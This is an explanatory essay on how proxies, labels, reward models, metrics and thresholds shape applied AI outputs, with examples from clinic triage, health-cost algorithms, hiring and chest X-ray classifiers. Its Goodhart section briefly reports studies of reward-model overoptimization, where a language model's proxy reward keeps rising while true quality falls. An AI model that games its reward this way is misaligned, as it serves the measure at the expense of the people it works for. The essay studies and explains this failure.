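# How Rewards and Metrics Shape What Applied AI Systems Produce, and How to Fit Them to the Setting

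## How an objective becomes an output

In machine learning, an objective is the quantity that developers train a system to maximize or minimize. It might be the number of photographs a classifier gets wrong, the minutes people spend on a video site, or the scores raters give a chatbot's answers. A computer has to calculate this quantity repeatedly during training, so developers must write it as a formula or a program. Most of what people want from a system in a hospital, a welfare office or a school has no formula, so developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. A metric is any number that people use to judge a system or choose between systems, and most metrics are proxies too.

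*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, distinguishes what a designer wants from a system, what the designer writes down, and what the system does. Its example is a robot that has to carry a mug across a room quickly and without breaking anything. The designer might write a formula that rewards keeping away from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. The robot's behaviour will follow this formula, which doesn't include breakage itself.

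### Where objectives enter

A hypothetical clinic buys software that sorts the messages patients send through its website and drafts replies for staff to check. The clinic wants patients to reach the right care in time and nurses to type less.

A predictive model sorts the messages, and the developers must first decide what it predicts. Nobody marked the clinic's old messages as urgent or not, but the records show whether each patient went to an emergency department within two days, so the developers use that outcome as the target label. A patient who should have gone but stayed home counts as not urgent.

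They then fit the model by supervised learning, which means learning from examples that come with answers. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each old message, training compares the model's prediction with the label and shifts the parameters slightly to make the prediction less wrong. The loss function defines how wrong a prediction is. Under squared error, if a patient did make an emergency visit, a predicted chance of 0.7 has a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and a predicted chance of 0.2 has a loss of 0.64. The aim of training is to find the parameters with the smallest average loss over all the examples. Squared error gives the same loss to a missed emergency and a false alarm when the errors are of the same size, even if the missed emergency is worse for the patient.

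A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the messages it gives a 20 per cent chance of leading to an emergency visit, about 20 in 100 do. Calibration alone does not make a model useful, because a model that gave every message the clinic's average rate of emergency visits would be calibrated but could not separate high-risk messages from low-risk ones.

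The model gives each message a probability, but the nurses need a queue, so someone has to pick a decision threshold. For example, messages that score above 0.2 might go to the top. Raising the threshold to 0.5 interrupts the nurses less often but leaves more sick people waiting, even though the model's parameters stay the same.

The drafting is the work of a language model. Its developers first trained it to predict the next word in a great deal of text, an objective that Rudner and Toner describe as a powerful but far from perfect proxy for giving sensible answers. After that comes reinforcement learning, in which the model has no correct answer to copy. It produces something, a score comes back, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The score is the reward, and the model, seen as a rule for choosing outputs, is the policy. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling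 for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write this out for language models. At each step the policy chooses the next token (a word or a piece of one), given the prompt and the text so far, and training seeks the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Where the only reward comes at the end, the sum reduces to

J(π) = E[R(x, y)],

the average score R that policy π earns for a complete reply y to a prompt x. A single number then covers the whole reply, and it carries no information about which sentence earned it. The number may come from a program, from people, or from a reward model, a second model that developers train to imitate people's judgments.

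By now the developers have several finished versions of the assistant and can release only one, so they score them all on some metric and pick the winner. Picking the best of twenty versions changes no parameters, so it is easy to forget, but it pushes the product towards the metric much as training does. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that candidates at this stage are often close in overall quality and good at different things. A clear lead on one prominent leaderboard can therefore decide which version is released.

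### Why one score cannot serve every setting

Whether the clinic's patients get a good reply depends on the setting as well as the text. The setting, or context of use, is who uses an output, for what purpose, under which norms, and how an error would affect them. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, add workflow and time pressure, which a test of the model alone leaves out. They imagine a railway company that uses software to rank job applicants. The ranking affects hiring partly through the scores and partly because busy staff open the top applications first.

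The function u(c, r) measures the usefulness of a response r in a setting c. A context-appropriate output is a response with a high u(c, r), meaning that it serves the setting's purpose and follows its norms. A metric computed from the response alone is a function s(r) that does not depend on c.

In an invented example, a patient writes to her clinic that an hour ago she got the worst headache of her life, and that it came on within seconds. The clinic's AI assistant drafts three replies. Reply A is two sentences long and opens by telling her to get emergency care. Reply B spends several paragraphs on the causes of headaches, pain relief and keeping a diary, and mentions emergency care only in its last line. Reply C is warm and suggests rest and water, but doesn't tell her to seek care. The clinic could score the drafts by patient ratings, by how much of a headache checklist they cover, or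 by whether urgent advice comes first.

| Reply | Patient rating | Checklist coverage | Mean of the two | Urgent advice first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |

If the clinic chooses by ratings, it sends C, the only reply that could leave her at home with a bleed in the brain. If it chooses by the mean of ratings and coverage, it sends B, and she has to read to the end to find the sentence she needs. It sends A only if it chooses by the last column.

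Now suppose another patient asks about the mild headache he gets most Friday afternoons after a week at a screen, and the same three texts are the possible replies. The scores for coverage and the position of urgent advice depend only on the text, so they don't change. Suppose the ratings don't change either. Selecting by the last column still gives A, which would send a man with tired eyes to an emergency department. Selecting by the mean still gives B, which is now the right reply. Selecting by ratings gives C, which is harmless but lacks some detail.

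Adjusting the weights can't fix this, because A is better for the first patient and B is better for the second. A score s(r) that depends only on the text ranks A and B the same way for both patients, so it is wrong for at least one of them. To match usefulness in both settings, the score must also take the setting c as an input, s(c, r), which requires a way to identify the setting.

Average usefulness can hide this problem when urgent messages are rare. Suppose the clinic's doctors rate the usefulness of replies A, B and C at 1.0, 0.3 and 0 for the urgent message and at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6 for the routine one, and that 5 messages in 100 are urgent. Always sending B gives an average of 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.87. Sending A for urgent messages and B for routine ones gives 0.905. The two policies would look similar on a dashboard, but the first gives urgent patients replies that are less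 than a third as useful.

### Goodhart's law as a matter of selection

The problem with optimizing hard for a proxy is usually known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several mechanisms. In the most basic one, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for cases where the proxy overstates the true value, even if nobody cheats and the world doesn't change. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is imperfectly correlated with ability, so the tallest candidate is probably not the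 best.

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let the proxy score be P = V + E, where V is a candidate's true value and E is an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. For a candidate with P = s, V and E have equal expected values because they are interchangeable in this set-up, and those values add up to s. The expected true value is therefore s/2. When the variances differ, it is s multiplied by Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives a more general form of this formula.

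Selecting from more candidates widens the gap between proxy score and true value. In units of the standard deviation of V, the best-scoring of 10 candidates has an average proxy score of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. For the best of 1,000, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3, so the gap more than doubles. The true value also rises, and the top scorer still has the highest expected true value, because each candidate's expected true value is half its score. In this mild form of Goodhart's law, the selected candidate tends to be worse than its score suggests, but someone who knows the variances can correct for this in advance.

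How mild the effect is depends on the assumptions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, still treated the proxy as the sum of the goal and an error, but changed the distribution of the error. With normal errors, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are less rare, and that tail is heavier than the goal's, the correlation among the top scorers can turn negative, and further selection does damage. As a rough limit for such cases, they suggest selecting no smaller a fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. Even a correlation of 0.9 permits selecting only about the top half, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require 0.99995. They also drop the assumption that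 the error is independent of the goal, and construct a case in which pushing the proxy up drives the goal down without limit.

True value also fell in an experiment by Gao and colleagues. They used a large model to stand in for human judges, trained smaller models to imitate its judgments, and then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores. The large model's score first rose and then declined, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Independent, normally distributed error in those scores could not have caused the decline. Gao and colleagues thought it more likely that optimisation had pushed the answers outside the range on which the smaller models were trained. For instance, longer answers may be better within the training examples, and a model that has learned this will keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. The experiment used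 models from the GPT-3 generation and no human participants, so it is better evidence that such a decline can happen than of when it would begin in current systems.

### Three ways for a proxy to fail

People tend to say "the metric was bad" about faults that need different repairs.

The proxy may be the wrong quantity. Courts in the United States want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but developers often train the models that predict this on re-arrests. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, note that arrest rates differ by race even for offences that people of different races commit at similar rates. A model can therefore predict arrests accurately but crime quite inaccurately. Amazon's experimental résumé screener, which Rudner and Toner describe, had the same fault.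 The company wanted the tool to give strong candidates high marks, but trained it on people it had already hired. The tool marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". More data of the same kind would not have helped in either case, because it would still have measured the wrong quantity.

One way to check a suspect proxy is to see whether it also predicts something else that should be related to the goal. Coston and colleagues cite a child-welfare tool that scores reports of maltreatment by the likelihood that the child will be removed from home. Researchers defended using removal as the label by showing that children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital later with injuries. This is decent evidence, though a second measure can have the same defects as the proxy.

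A sound proxy can also be measured badly. Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by the votes of visitors, who compare two anonymous answers at a time. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models landed between them. The margins of error were around 20 points each way, so chance explains the difference, but a company that may test privately and publish only its best result can rank higher by luck. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Most of the team works at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the test with identical copies is simple enough to trust anyway. More votes would reduce this kind of error but not a consistent bias, such as the extra marks for fluency or wordiness that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in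 AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of.

Developers often fail to check for either fault. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4 per cent offered evidence of measuring what they claimed to measure. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. This may be partly because developers go straight from a loose idea such as "a good reply" to a scoring instrument, a habit that Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. Without an explicit definition of the idea, nobody can tell whether a strange score comes from the wrong instrument or from careless use of the right one.

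Finally, a proxy that works in one setting can fail in another. Suppose the clinic collects thousands of careful ratings on routine questions, and the better replies do get higher ratings. It then starts using the assistant on its night line, where a much larger share of the messages are urgent. The ratings are as precise as before and still measure patients' satisfaction with a reply, but they no longer rank the replies by usefulness. Collecting more ratings from daytime patients will not reveal this, so the clinic would have to gather evidence at night.

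## Choosing what the system predicts

The developers of the clinic's sorting model trained it to predict emergency visits because the clinic's records contained them. A patient who has no car or fears the bill goes to the emergency department less often than an equally sick patient who lives across the road. An accurate model will therefore give her a lower probability, and her message will wait longer. Further training won't fix this, because she really is less likely to go.

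### Equal need, unequal labels

Write the target label as Y = N + G, where N is a person's true need and G is the gap between that need and what the records show. Under squared error, the best possible prediction from a set of information X is the average label among people who share that information:

E[Y | X] = E[N | X] + E[G | X].

More data and a better model bring predictions closer to this sum, including the gap. If G averaged zero for every X, it would drop out of the sum. If G were the same for everyone, all scores would shift by the same amount and the ranking would not change. The gap causes harm when its average differs between groups and X contains information about group membership.

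Suppose Ana and Ben have the same illnesses, and treating either of them properly costs $10,000 a year. Ana lives near a hospital and gets all of that care. Ben works shifts, lives two bus rides away and gets $7,000 worth. If spending repeats exactly from year to year, a model that predicts next year's cost to be the same as last year's makes no errors and needs no other information about them. If a programme for the sickest patients takes everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, Ana gets in and Ben doesn't. If Ben still received $3,000 less care than he needed, he would have to need more than $11,000 of care to qualify.

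Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would show no error. The problem appears only when someone compares the needs of patients with the same score. Among patients with a score of $9,000, those with Ana's access to care need $9,000 worth of treatment, while those with Ben's need $12,000.

### Health costs as a stand-in for health

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used. They had the software's inputs, scores and objective, which outside researchers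 rarely get, and could link them to medical records.

The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically referred patients to the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and it asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The sample was 43,539 White and 6,079 Black insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015.

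At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Yet the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. Both results can hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which is the difference in G between the two groups, in dollars.

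To measure the effect on places in the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward for the programme rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Real software would produce a smaller increase, because the simulation used the patients' actual health that year, which nobody knows in advance.

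Cost was a defensible label. The programmes exist partly to save money, sick people cost more on average, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. But total cost combines spending on the emergency care the programmes try to prevent and the primary care they try to increase.

The researchers then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest.

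| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last, but the models differ by only a few percentage points on each outcome, so a hospital comparing them by accuracy might think the choice hardly mattered.

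Doctors could have corrected the scores, because the hospital asked them to consider the patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, but they didn't change much. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each score band. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

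When the researchers contacted the software's manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Obermeyer and colleagues report that the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. In 2019 the new label was still experimental, and they hoped to include it in a later version of the product.

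The replacement label, a count of chronic conditions, is probably flawed too, because it depends on diagnoses and a patient has to see a doctor to get one. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the true disparity was larger than 4.8 conditions against 3.8, and a model trained on diagnoses would still understate their needs. The study also couldn't show whether the patients favoured by a new label would do better in the programme. Its evidence that cost was the wrong label is therefore stronger than its evidence about which label is right.

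### Asking the patient instead of the expert

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, usually on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade, and earlier research often attributed this to causes outside the knee, such as stress. The extra pain could also come from something in the knee that the grade doesn't measure.

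In 2021, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported in that knee, instead of the standard severity grade. They trained it on 25,049 images and tested it on 1,295 other patients. Adjusting for the severity grade shrank the racial gap in pain by 9 per cent, while adjusting for the network's score shrank it by 43 per cent, according to slides on the study from the National Academies.

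Reported pain is subjective and depends on much besides the knee. It could still work as a label because the network's only input was the X-ray, so it could learn only the part of pain that the image helps to predict. An X-ray might reveal a patient's race, which would let the network predict pain without finding anything wrong in the knee. The researchers checked for this, and the score still predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did among patients of the same race. The network also needed a varied training set. When the researchers left all the Black patients out of it, the network reduced the racial gap by 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did, down from about 4.9 times.

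The network explained only 16 per cent of the variation in pain (the radiologists' grade explained 10 per cent), and nobody knows which features of the knee it uses. Under a rough rule for knee replacement that requires severe pain and severe arthritis, using the network's score would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualify from 11 to 22 per cent. It would take a trial to find out whether surgery would help those patients.

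### Outcomes that nobody sees

Many organisations see an outcome only for the people they decided in favour of or chose to investigate, which is known as the selective labels problem. A court finds out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases him. An employer finds out how well applicants work only if it hires them, and a doctor who doesn't order a test won't find out what it would have shown.

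Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge also notices things the records leave out, such as whether a relative came to vouch for the defendant, and releases the 40 who seem steadiest. Police later re-arrest 4 of them. If the judge had released the other 60, police would have re-arrested 24 of those. A model trained on the released defendants will predict a 10 per cent risk of re-arrest for everyone with this record. A court that trusted the model and released all 100 would expect 10 re-arrests and get 28.

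Re-arrest is also a poor measure of crime, as racial differences in arrest rates show, and decisions based on it can make it less accurate. If police send more patrols to a district because of a model's predictions, they will make more arrests there, and the next round of training data will make the district appear to have more crime even if the amount of crime hasn't changed.

Child-welfare screening has both problems. Some agencies use a model to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate, and one possible label is re-referral, a second report about the same child within a set time. The agency cares about harm, but re-referral also depends on who sees the family. Teachers, nurses and benefits staff see some families every week and others almost never, so two equally safe children can have very different chances of a second report. A baby whom no outsider sees may be in danger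 and never be reported again. Investigations also affect the label. If a caseworker visits and finds the family some help, there may be no second report, and the visit will look unnecessary in the record.

Re-referral at least depends on people outside the agency. Removal from home, the other common label, is the agency's own decision, so a model trained on it learns partly to predict what the agency will do. The agency also can't observe what would have happened if a child it removed had stayed home.

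### Paying an algorithm to explore

Developers of hiring software sometimes fill in missing outcomes with an assumption. Some train the model to predict which applicants a recruiter will interview, because every applicant has that label. Others count everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure, much as the clinic's developers counted patients who stayed at home as not urgent. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, object that both hiring methods confuse the recruiter's decision with the applicant's quality. They trained their own models only on applicants who had interviews, and tried rewarding the algorithm for choosing people it had little data on.

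The data were 88,666 applications to a large American company between 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95 per cent of applicants on the application alone, and 90 per cent of interviews didn't lead to a hire. The label was whether an interviewed applicant joined the company.

A standard model ranks applicants by their predicted chance of being hired. The alternative comes from research on bandit problems, in which someone has to choose repeatedly while still learning which choices pay off (the name refers to slot machines). It scores each applicant as

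score = Ê[Y | X] + α·B(X), with B(X) = √((X − X̄)ᵀV⁻¹(X − X̄)).

Ê[Y | X] is the same kind of prediction as before. B is the exploration bonus, which grows as an applicant's characteristics X move away from the average X̄, especially on characteristics that vary little in the training data. V measures this variation. The weight α was 1.96, so the score is roughly the most optimistic estimate consistent with the data.

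Suppose an applicant with a very common background has a predicted chance of 0.30 and a bonus B of 0.02. His score is 0.30 + 1.96 × 0.02 ≈ 0.34. Another applicant, with an unusual degree, has a predicted chance of 0.25 and a B of 0.08, so her score is about 0.41 and she gets the interview. After the company has interviewed more people like her, B might fall to 0.03 for that group. Later applicants like her will then score about 0.31 and rank below applicants like him, unless the interviews have raised their predicted chance.

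| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Model with exploration bonus | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

Both models did far better than the recruiters on hiring, but the two models chose very different people. The bonus lowered the hiring rate by about five percentage points compared with the standard model. The algorithm had no diversity target. Its inputs included race, ethnicity and gender, but a version without them still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did. The effect may not last, because the bonus shrinks as data accumulate, and selection then depends on the applicants' results.

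The company never ran either algorithm, so for applicants whom the recruiters had turned down, Li and colleagues estimated the chance of a hire from similar applicants who did get interviews. This assumes that recruiters had no important information beyond what was in the data, an assumption that failed in the example of the judge. It is easier to believe here, because the recruiters never met the applicants and worked from largely the same online form as the algorithms. It could also be tested, because applications went to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If the strict recruiters had been spotting talent that the data missed, the applicants they let through should have done better at interview than those the lenient ones let through, but they did no better.

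Whether someone is hired still depends on the company's own judgment, including any biases its interviewers have. Job ratings and promotions showed the same pattern, but this is weak evidence because few employees had them.

Exploring does little harm in hiring, where a mistake wastes a few hours of an interviewer's time. But to explore, a court would have to release people it thought dangerous, and a child-welfare agency would have to leave some alarming reports uninvestigated. In such settings, comparing strict and lenient officials who are randomly assigned similar cases gives some of the same information without new risks, though only about the borderline cases on which they disagree.

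### Whether to predict at all

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), doubt that better labels are enough. They use the term "predictive optimization" for using machine learning to predict what will happen to an individual and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They argue that such systems fall short of the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers claim for them. They also say that the same flaws, including mismatched labels, recur across applications and that redesign doesn't easily remove them. They would therefore make developers show that a system is justified before anyone uses it.

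A decision-maker usually needs to know what an action would change, which a risk score doesn't show. Suppose a nurse's visits would lower one patient's chance of an emergency admission from 90 to 88 per cent and another's from 50 to 20 per cent. A nurse following a perfect risk score would visit the first patient, but visiting patients like the second would prevent fifteen times as many admissions. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems avoid this difficulty by assuming that the sickest patients benefit most.

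Another objection is that prediction can distract from the institution that makes the decisions. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, write that a more accurate model for predictive policing would leave many of the ethical concerns about policing unresolved. They suggest not using an algorithm when ethnicity influences almost all the available information, or when earlier attempts to remove a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response.

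The usual reply is that a person would decide without the model, and people are often worse. Psychologists have compared expert judgment with simple statistical rules since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published a book on the subject. Li and colleagues cite a survey of this research that found experts "virtually never better than a mechanical judgment rule". In their own data on interviewed applicants, recruiters' preferences had almost no relation to who was hired, and the applicants they preferred were slightly less likely to be hired. Li and colleagues also cite a study of hiring for software engineering jobs, in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé.

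This reply is persuasive when the label is close to what people want, because then the comparison between person and model is meaningful. It is much weaker when the label is a poor substitute. Showing that a model predicts re-arrest better than a judge does isn't much of a defence if the judge was trying to prevent violence. An agency also has alternatives besides unaided judgment. It can use a short published rule, draw lots among people who qualify, or pay for more places so that it turns fewer people away. Wang and her co-authors seem right about where the burden of proof should lie when the institution creates its own labels and a wrong decision is hard to undo, as in removing children from home. Their argument is weaker for choosing whom to interview, since the company soon finds out how the interview went and can change course.

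### Better labels and what they cost

A label audit takes fewer resources than any other repair. The auditor compares groups of people with similar scores on a measure of need that the developers didn't use as the label. This requires far less data than training a model. If the number of chronic conditions has a standard deviation of 3, then with 400 patients from each group near the threshold, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 3 × √(2/400) ≈ 0.21. A gap of one condition, like the one in the hospital study, would be easy to detect. However, the auditor needs the scores, the second measure and each person's group in one place, and companies that sell proprietary software rarely give outsiders all three.

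Coston and colleagues would start earlier, when an organisation is considering whether to build a tool, by having it answer a list of questions about validity and document the answers. This takes some meetings and may lead the organisation to decide against building the tool.

Combining several labels makes the model depend less on the faults of any one of them, but someone has to set the weights. The manufacturer's index of health and cost implicitly treats a flare-up of diabetes as equal to some sum of money. A developer who predicts cost alone also makes a choice about weights, giving health none except through its effect on cost. Developers can instead train a separate model for each label and have staff review the people on whom the models disagree, though this review takes time.

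Outcomes closer to need tend to be rarer and take longer to observe. Every hospital has X-rays with a radiologist's reading attached, but according to the National Academies slides, X-rays paired with patients' own reports of pain are much harder to find. An employer can count hires within weeks, while promotions take years and exist only for people it hired. A smaller set of better labels may also give noisier predictions, so a developer has to judge whether removing the gap is worth the extra random error. Changing the label also changes what a score means. If the clinic replaced emergency visits with nurses' judgments of urgency, a score of 0.2 would no longer mean a 20 per cent chance of an emergency visit, and the clinic would have to choose its threshold again.

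## Weighing errors with loss functions and thresholds

The clinic can work out where to set its threshold from the costs of its two possible errors. A false positive sends a nurse to a message that could have waited, and a false negative leaves a sick patient waiting. Call their costs C_FP and C_FN, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If a message has a probability p of being urgent, moving it to the top of the queue has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_FP, and leaving it in place has an expected cost of p·C_FN. Moving it up is cheaper when (1 − p)·C_FP < p·C_FN, which rearranges to

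p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed emergency is 9 times as bad as a needless interruption, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01. The formula also shows what an existing threshold implies. A clinic with a threshold of 0.2 is treating a missed emergency as four times as bad as an interruption. If its manager thinks a missed emergency is worse than that, the threshold should be lower.

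With more than two options there is no single threshold, but the reasoning is the same. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) assigns a loss to every choice under every true state and picks the choice with the lowest expected loss. Suppose an immediate call from a doctor has a loss of 5 if a message isn't urgent and 0 if it is. A nurse's call later that day has a loss of 1 if the message isn't urgent and 10 if it is, because of the delay. Leaving the message in the ordinary queue has a loss of 0 if it isn't urgent and 50 if it is. The nurse's call is then the best choice when the probability that the message is urgent is between about 0.02 and 0.29.

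These calculations assume that the clinic has enough staff to act on every message above the threshold. They also require calibrated probabilities, and a model can lose its calibration when the mix of cases changes. Suppose 5 in 100 messages are urgent by day and 20 in 100 at night. If urgent messages look the same day and night, and so do routine ones, the clinic can correct the model for night use without retraining it. It multiplies the probability of urgency by 0.20/0.05 = 4 and the probability of no urgency by 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84, then rescales the two to add up to 1. A daytime probability of 0.10 becomes about 0.35 at night. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) combines this correction with the cost threshold in a single rule.

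### Scores that favour honest probabilities

To get usable probabilities, developers train with a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probability. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Squared error qualifies. If the true probability is q and the model reports p, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

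The last term doesn't depend on p, so the loss is smallest at p = q. Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is strictly proper too. It equals −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't, so it grows without limit as a wrong prediction becomes more confident.

Absolute error, the distance between prediction and outcome, isn't proper, though it looks just as reasonable. For a message with a true chance of 0.2, reporting 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, while reporting 0 has an expected loss of only 0.2. Training on absolute error therefore pushes the model towards reporting 0 for every message with less than a 50 per cent chance of being urgent. No threshold could then separate a 1 per cent risk from a 40 per cent risk.

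Squared error and log loss don't account for how bad each kind of error is, so two clinics where errors have different consequences can use the same model and set different thresholds.

### Training with the costs

Many developers instead build how serious each error is into the loss function, by multiplying the loss on the cases that matter most. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested training models with the same weights people will use to judge them, and found that this failed on both chest X-rays and a standard set of everyday photographs.

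For the X-rays, they used 91,324 images, each labelled with one disease or with "no finding", and kept a fifth for testing. They trained a neural network with the loss on pneumonia images weighted 99 to 1 against every other class. They also trained the same network without weighting the loss, then used a formula to apply the 99 to 1 weighting to its predictions. They repeated this with other diseases, with weights that made up for the rarity of each class, and with the photographs, using a different kind of network.

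The table gives averages over five runs. Weighted loss is what the weighted training was meant to minimise. Classification utility counts only correct final labels, with more credit for those in the emphasised class.

| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, weights afterwards | Utility, weights in training | Utility, weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
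| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All X-ray classes, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats (10 classes of photograph) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees (100 classes) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Weighted training had a higher average weighted loss than the other method in every row. In every row except infiltration, its best run was worse than the other method's worst run. For pneumonia, the gap was 7 per cent and appeared after every pass through the training data in every run, so a lucky stopping point can't explain it.

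Autor and colleagues explain the result by pointing out that a loss function does two jobs. It determines which output is best given what the model has learned, which they call choosing. It also determines how much the loss falls when the model gets better at telling cases apart, which they call learning. Take the case of two classes, and suppose that the information in an X-ray implies a probability q of pneumonia. With a weight w on pneumonia, the expected log loss is −wq log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and the output that minimises it is

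p = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

At w = 99, a q of 0.01 gives an output of 0.5. Diagnosing pneumonia whenever the output exceeds 0.5 is therefore the same as using the cost threshold of 0.01, so weighting produces the right decisions. But a q of 0.10 gives an output of 0.92, and a q of 0.50 gives 0.99. A model that learns to tell a 10 per cent risk from a 50 per cent risk hardly changes its output, so its loss falls by a smaller percentage than it would without weighting. For instance, suppose half the patients in a group have a 10 per cent risk and half have a 50 per cent risk, and the model starts by giving them all a 30 per cent risk. Learning to separate them cuts the ordinary log loss by 17 per cent but the weighted loss by only 11 per cent.

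The theory allows exceptions. Autor and colleagues note that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. Near the threshold of 0.01, the weighted output rises from 0.33 to 0.67 as q goes from 0.005 to 0.02. Only 0.3 per cent of the training images showed pneumonia, so many of the useful distinctions may have been in this range. The experimental result for pneumonia is therefore more convincing than the explanation.

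They also considered a standard statistical explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise, but it can't fully account for the results. The unweighted predictions did clearly worse than weighted training until the researchers adjusted them.

Utility didn't improve for cardiomegaly or infiltration, and most of the other gains were small. The study is a working paper with two applications, and it reports each method's best result on the test images, which overstates how well both would do on new images. Three of the researchers had earlier studied pneumonia with only two classes and found a much smaller effect, so the harm from weighting may depend on the number of classes.

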